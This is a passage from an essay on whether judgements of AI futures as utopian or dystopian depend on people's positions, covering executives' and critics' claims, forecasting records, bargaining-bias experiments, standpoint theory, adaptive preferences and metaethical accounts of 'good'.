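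Claims about AI's benefits also became more confident as they passed from developers to other people. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This resembles what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough in a 1990 study of missile guidance. People who rely on a technology but didn't build it are often surer of it than its builders, who know its weaknesses.

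The enthusiasm extended beyond companies. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Shared equally, that would be about $1.75 million for every person alive, but the estimate doesn't imply that the money would be shared.

Leach's study is better evidence that this way of talking was common than that it was nearly universal. Leach started from theories about hidden power, looked for framings that favour industry, and quoted representative passages instead of counting how often each view appeared. Distribution did come up at the first hearing, where Blumenthal himself described the displacement of millions of workers as perhaps the biggest nightmare. Leach also calls the participants overwhelmingly representative of industry, counting ten of sixteen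 as such. But 21 people testified, and Leach's list puts Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent critics of how companies develop AI, partly in the industry category.

### The case against the visions

Leach takes a precedent from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that had a high initial cost but let large farms pick tomatoes quickly and cheaply. The harvester was a success when measured by the cost of picking a tomato, but it eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organization representing farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests, and many people dismissed the complaint as opposition to progress.

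Critics of AI companies think something similar is happening on a larger scale. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the companies to colonial empires. She says they take resources that aren't theirs, such as the work of artists and writers, depend on badly paid labour, and control much of the research that might expose their faults. Like the empires, they also have a civilizing mission, which is to benefit everyone by creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. On Hao's account, the promise of universal benefit helps the companies acquire money and power, which in turn keep the benefits from reaching everyone.

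In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say they think seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, have driven the race to build AGI. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for these movements, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promised utopia ranks people as eugenics did, while others bear the costs. They also argue that developers should build tools for particular tasks instead of AGI, because testing requires a defined purpose and nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

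A large enough promise can also make every present harm look trivial. Leach complains that the hearings let current harms go largely unconsidered on the assumption that future benefits will outweigh them. Even a 1% chance of Russell's $14 quadrillion has an expected value of $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Next to that sum, low wages in Nairobi or lost jobs in Ohio would look negligible, however widespread, and the people harmed needn't be among those who benefit.

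### An interested source may be right

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Gebru and Torres come close to it when they trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, since a project with eugenic origins could still turn out well. Their argument about testing doesn't have this problem, and neither do Hao's reports about wages and resources, because anyone can check them without knowing who influenced whom. On the other side of the debate, Khosla comes close to the same fallacy when he writes that most people who write AI dystopias pontificate from "ivory towers", insulated from the drudgery that most Americans face. He is right to ask what AI could do for people who can't get a doctor, but a comfortable professor may still be correct that wages will fall.

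A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will raise most people's incomes, and an executive predicts that it will. If the executive would have predicted this 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise that estimate only to about 54%. A prediction from an economist with nothing at stake, who would have made it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false, should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. The executive's forecast is still slight evidence *for* the claim, and if he gives reasons that the listener can check, his interests no longer matter much.

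By the same reasoning, people should pay attention when executives admit something that hurts them. Altman's prediction that most people would lose without new policy and Amodei's warning about jobs look like such admissions, but warnings can also help sell a product. Employers will want to buy a machine that can do half of all entry-level office work, and investors will want to own it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism in which a company's boasts are repeated in an alarmed tone. Amodei reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when the company was publicly urging more regulation. His support for taxing AI companies, and the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth, are better evidence of sincerity because they would cost money.

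Critics and people who predict disaster have interests as well. They sell books, compete for grants and build reputations, and someone known for calling AI a bubble loses standing whenever AI works. Their organizations can be rich. Leach's notes link to a Politico report on a $665 million cryptocurrency fortune behind the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter calling for a pause. The sums at AI companies are far larger, though, and critics don't gain ownership of data centres by persuading people.

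### A good record on capabilities

Forecasters' interests matter less once their predictions can be checked against a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and Todd reckons readers would have done well to treat their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, also underestimated progress, although many people had accused him at the time of believing company leaders' hype.

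AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a much worse grade. It counted one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are too few to support a percentage, and the site picks high-profile ones. The two scorecards differ partly because the ledger marks a prediction as wrong if it misses its date, while Todd's rule allows a delay of up to a year. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI wrote all or almost all of the code for some engineers at his company.

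Todd's result weakens the critics' case on capabilities. Leach, for example, concludes that the technology will never live up to the hype, but its capabilities have so far lived up to most of it. There are two reasons, though, to expect company leaders to be good at predicting capabilities but no better than others at predicting who benefits.

The first reason is that executives know more about the technology than about who will gain from it. They see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered, but they have no comparable view of future tax law, union contracts or competition between their customers, which will decide where the income goes. The second reason is the process that van Lente described. When an executive promises a more capable model, thousands of people go to work to keep the promise, and investors punish the company if they fail. Usually nobody has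 the job of making sure that everyone shares the gains, even if the same executive has promised it.

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes made both kinds of forecast. He predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. The growth has come roughly on schedule, but the 15-hour week has not arrived, and Khosla still cites it as something to look forward to.

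Altman's 2021 essay has already had a smaller test of this kind. He predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they do. He also wrote that policy would have to change just as drastically, but Congress has barely started, and the United States has no American Equity Fund, which he proposed. That doesn't mean most Americans are now worse off, as he feared they would be without such a change. Payroll evidence so far shows a gap mainly among young workers in exposed jobs, and its cause is disputed.

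Amodei has made a similar distinction between what AI can do and what it has done for people. On 15 August 2026 he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Constantin reports that Amodei thought talk of curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that only actually curing it would win them over. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies produce new treatments all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access and lobbying, and on how the gains are shared and who ends up with the power.

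## Does a person's position distort their judgement or inform it?

An AI executive has a stake in how AI turns out, and so does a clerk who may lose her job to it. People with no stake would be the best judges of an AI future if a stake only distorted judgement, but they have usually never built an AI system or lost a job to one, so they may also know less. Experiments support the worry about distortion, because people who take a side in a dispute quickly come to think that side is in the right. Several philosophers have argued instead that a position in society can give people evidence that others lack. Either idea could explain why AI experts are more hopeful than the public.

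### One lawsuit, two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of law and public policy students argue over a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other had too. Each then privately wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, with a small bonus for a close guess.

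The pairs had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, and each five minutes without a deal cost both students $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect.

Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony. In these pairs, the motorcyclist's guess of the judge's award was higher than the driver's by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles only after reading the testimony and writing down their guesses. Their guesses differed by about $7,000, which must have been chance, since neither student had a side yet. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle.

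The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the motorcyclists knew nothing that the drivers didn't. Taking a side must therefore have changed how the students read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that people evaluate information selectively. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators remembered more of the information that favoured their own side. Reading the testimony before taking a side seems to protect people from this bias, but almost nobody can judge AI in that order, because people know their own occupation and savings before they read anything about it.

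The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A statistical analysis of the old and new data combined favoured no effect, although Hippel and Hoeppner still consider their replication successful.

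### How interest picks a principle

A simpler experiment shows how two biased people can both sound reasonable. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study in which David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people to set the pay for ten hours' work when someone else had received $25 for seven hours of the same work. People who imagined they had worked the ten hours chose $35.24 on average, while those who imagined they had worked the seven chose $30.29.

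An equal hourly rate would give $35.71, so the first group came close to paying by the hour. The second group's figure is almost exactly halfway between $35.71 and $25, which would pay both people the same. A respectable principle supports each answer. When several principles are plausible, people can choose the one that suits them without noticing. Disputes about AI involve many such choices, including which baseline to use and how much weight to give a poor person's loss.

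Real negotiators seem to choose their baselines this way. Babcock and Loewenstein also review a study of Pennsylvania school boards and teachers' unions, which often settle pay by looking at comparable districts. The two sides listed different districts as comparable, and each tended to list ones that favoured its own case. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, cautions that this was not an experiment and that some of the answers may have been tactical.

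Expertise doesn't remove the bias. *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* (Frenkel and Stark, 2015) discusses a study of more than 2,000 California lawsuits that went to trial. In 61% of them, the plaintiff had rejected an offer about as good as the eventual result or better, and defendants made the equivalent mistake in 24%. Some litigants may have wanted their day in court more than the money. Their lawyers' years of experience made no appreciable difference.

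Warning people about the bias doesn't help much either. In earlier work by Babcock and Loewenstein, students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. Making people list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In an experiment with 98 business students, Babcock and colleagues found that this cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

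However, the exercise may work better on predictions than on ideas of fairness. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave the same lawsuit to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side or the other. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but the bias persisted in what they themselves considered fair, regardless of the judge's decision. If the same is true of disputes about AI, an executive and a trade unionist who examined the weak points in their own forecasts might come to agree on what will happen to wages, but they could still disagree, each in their own favour, on whether the result was fair.

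### The sun and the moon

In the lawsuit experiments, the researchers gave both sides the same evidence. Outside a laboratory, people in different positions see different things. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen analysed this in "Positional Objectivity" (1993), using the example of the sun and the moon. They look about the same size from Earth because the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away.

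Anyone with normal eyesight would make the same observation from Earth, but someone elsewhere in the solar system would see something different. Sen calls such an observation positionally objective, meaning that it depends on the observer's position rather than their identity. In his sense, a position includes anything that affects what people observe and that different people could share, such as short-sightedness or knowledge of statistics.

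It would be a mistake to infer that the sun and the moon *are* the same size. Yet anyone who had the same view and knew nothing about astronomy might infer this, so Sen calls the belief an objective illusion. People can correct it by comparing what is visible from several positions and looking for an account that explains all of it, which Sen calls a trans-positional assessment. This doesn't require an observer who has no position.

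Suppose a programmer finds that AI has halved the time her work takes, and a recent graduate finds that nobody is advertising junior programming jobs. Both may be right, and others in their positions would notice the same things. But they go wrong if she concludes that AI is good for programmers and he concludes that it is destroying the profession. A trans-positional account might be that experienced programmers now get so much done that their firms no longer hire beginners. That would explain both observations, and neither person could have established it alone.

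A judgement can be positionally objective and still be false or biased. Most people who played the motorcyclist would have guessed high, so the inflated guesses also depended more on the position than on the person. In Sen's framework, a bias that everyone in a position shares needs correcting from outside that position, as an optical illusion does.

### What the less powerful may see

Sen's account treats positions much alike. Standpoint theorists argue that some positions, often disadvantaged ones, are better than others for learning certain things. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock developed this idea in "The Feminist Standpoint" (1983), drawing on Karl Marx. In Marx's account, an owner sees labour mainly as something to buy, while workers also know from doing the work how goods get made. Hartsock argued that women's work, including housework and childcare, could similarly reveal social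 relations that men in power tended to overlook or regard as natural.

The philosopher Sandra Harding used this idea to advise researchers to start from the lives of marginalized people, because the problems these people face suggest questions that more privileged people don't think to ask. She called the result "strong objectivity", because researchers would have to examine their own background assumptions as critically as their data.

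Standpoint theory's weaker claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that people's position shapes what they notice. A call centre manager sees how many calls each agent handles per hour, while the agents hear which callers hang up in despair. The theory's stronger claim is that disadvantage can give people better knowledge. One reason is that people with little power have to understand those above them, who often don't need to understand them in return. Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, illustrates this with Blanche White, a Black housekeeper and amateur detective in Barbara Neely's novels. Blanche studies her employers closely because her wages and safety depend on them, but they barely notice her.

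Critics have raised at least three objections to the stronger claim:

1. Disadvantaged people don't share one outlook. An illustrator and a warehouse worker may both lose income to AI and agree about almost nothing else.
2. Disadvantage also deprives people of knowledge. They may have had less schooling, and they rarely get to see a company's internal data.
3. If all knowledge comes from some position, nobody seems to have a neutral place from which to declare one position better than another. The philosopher Louise Antony called a version of this problem the "bias paradox".

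The lawsuit research adds another difficulty, because being the injured party evidently doesn't protect people from bias. In the California study, plaintiffs misjudged their prospects more often than defendants did, though the defendants' mistakes were far more expensive.

Wylie replies to the critics in "Why Standpoint Matters" (2003). She agrees that social groups have no fixed nature that makes their members think alike, and that being oppressed doesn't automatically make anyone know better. Whether a position helps depends on the question, and people have to investigate to find out. She also grants that disadvantaged people may lack education and information. For Wylie, as for Hartsock, people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about how their place in society affects what they know.

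She answers the third objection by saying that researchers can compare claims without needing a neutral place. They can use ordinary standards, such as how well the claims fit the evidence, how consistent they are and how much they explain. A claim based on a housekeeper's experience has to pass the same tests as any other.

These replies make standpoint theory more plausible but also more modest. It gives researchers a reason to talk to workers before deciding what to measure, but not a reason to believe a worker over an executive whenever the two disagree. The Kenyan data workers who labelled text for OpenAI's contractor told *Time* that the material had disturbed them deeply, and a study that measured only labels per hour would have missed this.

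### Contented losers

Workers may be satisfied with their lives because they have learned to expect little, so their satisfaction doesn't settle how well their lives are going. The social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The book analyses adaptive preferences, which people have because their options are poor. In Elster's account, people adjust their preferences this way without being aware of it, which excludes those who deliberately learn to enjoy the options they have.

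Elster's main example was the Industrial Revolution. Suppose it made people richer but also made them want more, so that they ended up less satisfied than their grandparents. Elster argued that this wouldn't necessarily count against industrialization, since the grandparents might have been content only because they could imagine nothing better. By the same argument, if AI left people with fewer options and they came to accept it, their satisfaction wouldn't show that AI had been good for them.

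Sen cites a survey of an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows in India tended to be particularly deprived of food and medical care. A government that relied on these answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a labourer in the Indian state of Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln for decades. She earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but she didn't complain, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum proposes judging a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. Her list includes good health, education,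 play and some control over one's surroundings. She argues that a government should secure these as options and let people decide whether to use them.

Some members of Milanović's "surplus population" might tell a pollster in 2050 that they were happy with their state payments and cheap entertainment. On Elster's view, the pollster would need to know whether they had ever had a real chance of anything else.

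Outsiders can be too quick to dismiss people's own accounts of how well their lives go. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and non-disabled people often assume that they are making the best of a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that this assumes what non-disabled people need to prove, that disability makes a life worse. A programmer who can't imagine being happy without a career might make the same mistake about people who have stopped working.

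### Everybody's happy now

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) depicts an extreme case of adaptive preferences. Its World State grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes, from the clever Alphas to the Epsilons, whose brains it stunts before birth. It plays recordings to children as they sleep to teach them to be glad of their own caste. Adults have secure jobs, casual sex and a drug called soma that removes any remaining unhappiness. Almost everyone approves of the arrangement, including the lowest castes, yet most readers consider it a dystopia.

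The World State could automate much more than it does. Mustapha Mond, one of its ten Controllers, explains that the government once tried a four-hour working day in Ireland. This caused unrest and a large rise in soma use, so the state now suppresses labour-saving inventions to keep the lower castes busy.

If well-being is pleasure, the lives of the World State's citizens go very well. If it is getting what one wants, their lives also go well, unless desires the state implanted don't count. What the World State does to its contented citizens is clearly bad for them only if knowledge, love or freedom is good for people whether they want it or not.

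In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed settling such comparisons by asking people who have experienced both ways of life. The novel has two candidates, and they disagree. John, who grew up on a reservation outside the World State, comes to London, hates it and claims "the right to be unhappy". Mond was once a gifted physicist and has read the books that his government bans, but he thinks stability is worth the sacrifice. Neither man's judgement is independent of his position, since John learned his values from the reservation's religion and an old copy of Shakespeare, and Mond helps run the World State.

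Readers who condemn the World State are overruling nearly everyone who lives there. This is paternalistic because they claim to know what is good for those people better than the people themselves do. Similar reasoning could justify a good deal of bullying. In Huxley's novel, for example, John tries to free a group of low-caste workers by throwing their soma ration out of a window, and they riot.

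Doubting what someone's contentment proves, however, is different from overriding her choices. A reader can consistently think that the workers' approval is no evidence in favour of the World State and that John should have left their soma alone. Their approval is poor evidence because the government produced it and removed the alternatives. Someone who gave up work after AI took over her job, tried several other occupations and found that she preferred gardening would deserve to be believed. Real cases will often fall between these two. For example, if one company sold both the software that replaced a worker and the entertainment that then filled his days, it would have an interest in his contentment, so his approval would need more scrutiny.

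### Who knows what about an AI future?

Position can inform people about one question while biasing them on another, so it helps to take the questions separately.

| Position | Well placed to know | Less well placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| People who build AI | What current and unreleased systems can do | Who will receive the income |
| Employers | Which posts they will cut or leave empty | Whether the people affected find other work |
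| Workers in exposed jobs | What the job involves beyond its written description, and what losing it would cost them | How many jobs will appear elsewhere |
| Young applicants | How hard it is to get a first job | Whether AI is the reason |
| Economists | Totals, averages and long-run trends | Costs that nobody has recorded |

Even on the subjects they know best, people may need help from those in other positions. Workers know what a job loss does to their families, but they may not know how long the damage usually lasts. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan reported in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25% less several years later. Someone in her first month of unemployment could easily expect to recover sooner. But she could tell the economists about losses that earnings records leave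 out, such as friends at work or standing in the town.

Builders' knowledge can be just as incomplete. An engineer may know that a system passes a radiology test but not how much of the day a radiologist spends talking to surgeons and frightened patients. Together, the engineer and the radiologist can forecast the effect on the profession better than either could alone. Both also have a stake in the answer, so it would help if each started by listing the weaknesses in their own case.

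The table doesn't cover how much an owner's gain should count against a worker's loss. Owners know what the gain is worth to them and workers know how much the loss hurts them, and both are relevant evidence. But being an owner or a worker gives no one special authority on how to weigh the two, even if the answer turns out to depend on who is judging. Stark and Milyavsky's students stayed biased on this kind of question even after they had listed the weaknesses in their case.

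## Is there a fact about which future is better overall?

Suppose an owner in the 100-person society calls the AI outcome good, and a worker whose income it has cut from 40 to 30 calls it bad. They agree on everyone's income, they both compare the outcome with life today, and each has listed the weak points in their own case. They may still disagree, and it isn't obvious what about. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what the two are doing when they call the outcome good or bad.

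| Account | By calling the outcome good, the owner … | Can both verdicts be true? | Do the two disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" means "good for me" | reports that it makes his life go better | Yes | No |
| Relativism | reports that it meets a moral standard | Yes, if they judge by different standards | Relativists differ |
| Expressivism | expresses approval of it | Nobody can consistently accept both | Yes, in attitude |
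| Realism | reports a fact that doesn't depend on his verdict | No | Yes, about that fact |

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people who make moral claims are trying to report objective moral facts, but that there aren't any. On his view, someone who calls an AI future a utopia and someone who calls the same future a dystopia are both saying something false.

### "Good for me"

If "good" means "good for me", the owner and the worker are both right and don't disagree. This account explains why people's verdicts follow their interests, but it doesn't fit how people use the word.

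In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, Schroeder (2007) uses a test for words, such as "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. If Hans is in Boston and Franz isn't, Franz can say, "Hans speaks truly when he says 'I am in Boston', but I am not in Boston." If "good" worked like "I", the worker could say, "The owner speaks truly when he calls this outcome good, but it isn't good." But that sounds like a contradiction. She would more naturally say that he is wrong, or that he is thinking only of himself.

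The account also fails for people with nothing at stake. An economist abroad who calls the outcome bad isn't complaining about her own income. And people already use the phrase "good for" to mark a contrast with "good". In Schroeder's example, a tax policy can be good for a politician's friends without being good, or good without benefiting them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philippa Foot argued for a subtler version, in which calling something simply good can be short for saying it is good for some person the speaker hasn't mentioned. Others have added that it can mean good for people in general. That second meaning would give the owner and the worker something to argue about. But the AI outcome is good for 45 people and bad for 55, so to say whether it is good for people in general, they would have to weigh the gains against the losses, which is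 what they disagreed about in the first place.

### Relativism

Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the moral standard of a person or group. Gilbert Harman, the best-known modern defender of this view, compared moral truth with motion. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. In the same way, the same AI outcome could be good relative to one moral standard and bad relative to another.

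Under relativism, whether a moral judgment is true depends on the speaker's moral standard, not their income. If the owner and the worker accept the same standard, at most one of them is right, however much either has gained or lost. An owner who accepts an egalitarian standard could correctly call the outcome bad. Relativism supports the idea that one future is a utopia for the rich and a dystopia for the poor only if rich and poor people accept different standards.

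Harman thought that economic position helps shape moral standards. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he suggested that a morality is a tacit agreement between people of different wealth and power. Everyone benefits from a rule against harming others, but a rule that requires helping others mostly benefits the poor and weak, while the rich and strong would do most of the helping. The likely compromise is a strict duty not to harm and a much weaker duty to help, which is roughly what many people believe. People whose morality came from this compromise would condemn an owner who cheated his workers far more readily than one who simply kept the gains from AI.

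According to Peped's *Summary* for students, the first premise of Harman's argument is that a moral demand applies to a person only if it would be rational for her to accept it. If sharing would serve none of an owner's aims, he might have no reason to accept a demand to share. Harman would then conclude that the demand doesn't apply to him, whatever the workers think of him.

The main difficulty for relativism is that it can make the dispute disappear, just as equating "good" with "good for me" does. If the owner means "good by my standard" and the worker means "bad by mine", they aren't disagreeing. Saying that each verdict is justified for the person who makes it doesn't help. Peped reports that Harman saw that people who disagree about a moral question will also disagree about whether the other side's judgement is justified.

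Some newer relativists, whom Suikkanen distinguishes from the older kind in a survey for *The Bloomsbury Handbook of Ethics*, avoid this problem. They hold that the owner and the worker make claims about the same thing, but that the truth of each claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Judging by her own standard, the worker can correctly call the owner's claim false, and he can do the same to hers, so they do disagree. But if each knows that the other's verdict is just as correct by the other's standard, it is hard to see what either could achieve by arguing. The philosopher Crispin Wright argues in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021) that relativists have to stop treating evaluative language as a description of states of affairs, and that relativism then has no distinctive advantage left.

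### Different verdicts, different truths?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* separates the empirical thesis that people have deep moral disagreements from the metaethical thesis that moral truth is relative. People often infer the second from the first. Surveys and experiments partly support the observation that verdicts on AI vary with position. The philosophical claim that the truth also varies with position doesn't follow from this.

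In the motorcycle lawsuit experiment, students' guesses about the judge's award depended on which side they were on, but there was only one award. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can look up which AI future is better. Still, the experiment shows that people can disagree even when there is a single answer, so disagreement about AI futures doesn't by itself show that the truth varies from person to person. That conclusion needs another premise, for instance that people would not disagree so persistently if there were a single truth to find.

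That premise is least convincing when people's verdicts follow their interests, because bias would explain the pattern just as well. Disputes between owners and workers are therefore weaker evidence for relativism than disputes between people with nothing to gain. Economists and philosophers who choose different values for inequality aversion are a better example. If they still disagreed after sharing all their evidence and arguments, a realist would have more explaining to do. (Sen's positional objectivity doesn't make truth relative either, since a belief can be positionally objective and false.)

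If the worker and the owner both called the outcome good, it would still be good for one of them and bad for the other, because whether an outcome is good *for* someone depends on that person's position. Even a realist can accept this.

### Expressivism

Expressivists hold that calling an outcome good mainly expresses an attitude towards it instead of describing it. On this view, the owner is expressing approval of the AI outcome and the worker is expressing disapproval. Charles Stevenson, an early defender of this kind of view, called such conflicts disagreements in attitude. Two friends who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants disagree in this way, even if they believe the same things about the menus.

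In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard treats such attitudes as plans, including plans for situations one will never be in. The worker can plan what to do if she were an owner. If she plans to share the gains and the owner plans to keep them, they disagree about what to do in the same position, so their disagreement isn't just a clash of interests.

The strongest argument for expressivism is that it explains why moral judgments motivate people. Someone who calls an outcome bad usually wants to prevent it, whereas someone can describe an outcome without wanting to prevent it. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, observes that he typically expresses no preference when he judges an outcome worse *for* a certain person, but does when he judges it simply worse. Expressivists also don't need special moral facts to explain how two people who agree on a hundred incomes can still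 disagree morally.

Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivism doesn't make morality a matter of taste, though it may seem to. He calls his programme quasi-realism, and he thinks expressivists can talk about moral truth as everyone else does. On his account, to say it is true that the outcome is bad is just to say that the outcome is bad. The worker can add that it would be bad even if everybody learned to love it, as people do in *Brave New World*, and when she does, she also expresses disapproval of that situation.

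The best-known difficulty for the view that "bad" simply expresses disapproval comes from the philosopher Peter Geach. Someone who hasn't made up her mind can say "If the outcome is bad, the government should tax the owners" without disapproving of anything. If she later decides that the outcome is bad, she can infer that the government should tax the owners. This inference works only if "bad" means the same thing in the conditional and in her later judgment, so its meaning can't just be the disapproval she expresses when she calls the outcome bad. Gibbard answers that the meaning of a sentence is the combinations of beliefs and plans that it rules out. Critics doubt that this explains why those combinations are inconsistent.

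If Blackburn succeeds, expressivists can say everything that realists say about truth and error, and it becomes hard to tell what the two sides still disagree about.

### Realism

Realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton tries to base such truths on ordinary facts about people, starting with what is good for one person. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. If Lonnie were fully informed, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are in his interest. Railton then extends this account to society, where what is morally right is roughly what people would rationally approve of if they had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally.

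This gives the owner and the worker a factual question that neither can answer by looking at their own pay. It also helps explain some history. Railton argues that societies that neglect a group's interests tend to breed discontent, and that the unrest pressures them to take those interests into account. If displaced workers became angry enough to force a change in how society shares AI's gains, Railton could say that the injustice was part of the cause.

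However, counting interests equally doesn't settle how to combine them. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can rank the AI outcome and today's society in opposite orders, and both could say they count everyone equally. The owner could also accept everything Railton says about the social point of view and still ask why he should care about it. Railton accepts that people don't always have a reason to do what morality requires.

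In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that there are irreducibly normative truths, which no collection of natural facts could amount to and which are true in something like the way mathematics is. His strongest cases involve pain. In one, a man cares about his future suffering except when it will happen on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. He may know all the facts and want exactly what he chooses, but he still seems to be making a mistake. If he is, people can have reasons that don't depend on their desires, and an owner can have a reason to care about a worker's loss even if he doesn't care about it.

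Such truths have no effects, so it is hard to explain how anyone could detect them. Parfit relied on intuition and hoped that people's moral beliefs would converge under ideal conditions. He admitted that otherwise it would be hard to defend the claim that people can recognize these truths. Disagreement therefore threatens his realism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have also used disagreement to support realism. The owner and the worker, for example, argue as though one of them is mistaken.

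### Do we need both "good" and "good for"?

Several philosophers think that either "good" or "good for" makes no sense by itself, which would change the question before anyone could answer it.

G. E. Moore attacked the idea of "good for me" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that a good thing may belong to the person who gets it, but its goodness doesn't. If it is good that the owner has 1,000, this is simply good, and the worker has as much reason as the owner to count it. Moore concluded that egoists contradict themselves, because they hold that each person's happiness is the only good thing.

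Bernard Williams denied that there was any contradiction. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, agrees but thinks Moore was close to a better argument. People who judge acts by their consequences want the goodness of the consequences to explain why an act is right. Suppose the owner says he should support AI because it is good for him, and grants that stopping it would be good for the worker. He still has to explain why he should act on his good instead of hers. If he replies that it is *his*, he has only repeated that people should pursue their own good.

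In a later essay, *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, Regan applied the same doubt to kindness. He accepts that people should care about what happens in other people's lives, but he does not think this is best understood as a duty to promote their well-being. On a view like this, skilled work is good and its loss is bad, and the worker's life is just where the loss occurs. A follower of Moore can still say that an outcome promotes someone's interests, as in Regan's example of a man who inherits a fortune when his hated uncle dies on the verge of curing Alzheimer's disease.

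Geach had the opposite doubt. In "Good and Evil" (1956), he argued that "good" works like "small", in that the noun it describes supplies the standard. A small elephant isn't a small animal, and a good burglar needn't be a good person. Geach thought "event" was too empty a word to supply a standard, and "future" seems about as empty. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *On Goodness and Normativity*, similarly holds that to call something good is to say it is good in a certain respect. If Geach and Thomson are right, the owner and the worker can ask whether the outcome is good for the poor or good for economic growth, but not whether it is simply good.

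They could still ask what the government should do. Thomson distinguishes judgements that something is good in some respect from what she calls directives, such as the judgement that someone ought to move his rook. A legislature could therefore decide that it ought to tax the owners without first deciding which future is better overall.

Rejecting the idea of "better overall" creates a problem, however. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) points out that if no outcome is ever simply worse than another, and the only moral reason to prevent an outcome (apart from special obligations) is that it would be worse, then nobody has a moral reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everyone. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by finding the reason elsewhere, perhaps in what kindness requires. In *In defence of good simpliciter*, Cosker-Rowland (2015) reviews the sceptics' arguments, including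 Geach's and Thomson's, and concludes that none gives a good reason to abandon the idea of plain goodness.

### Can an outcome be worse from one position than from another?

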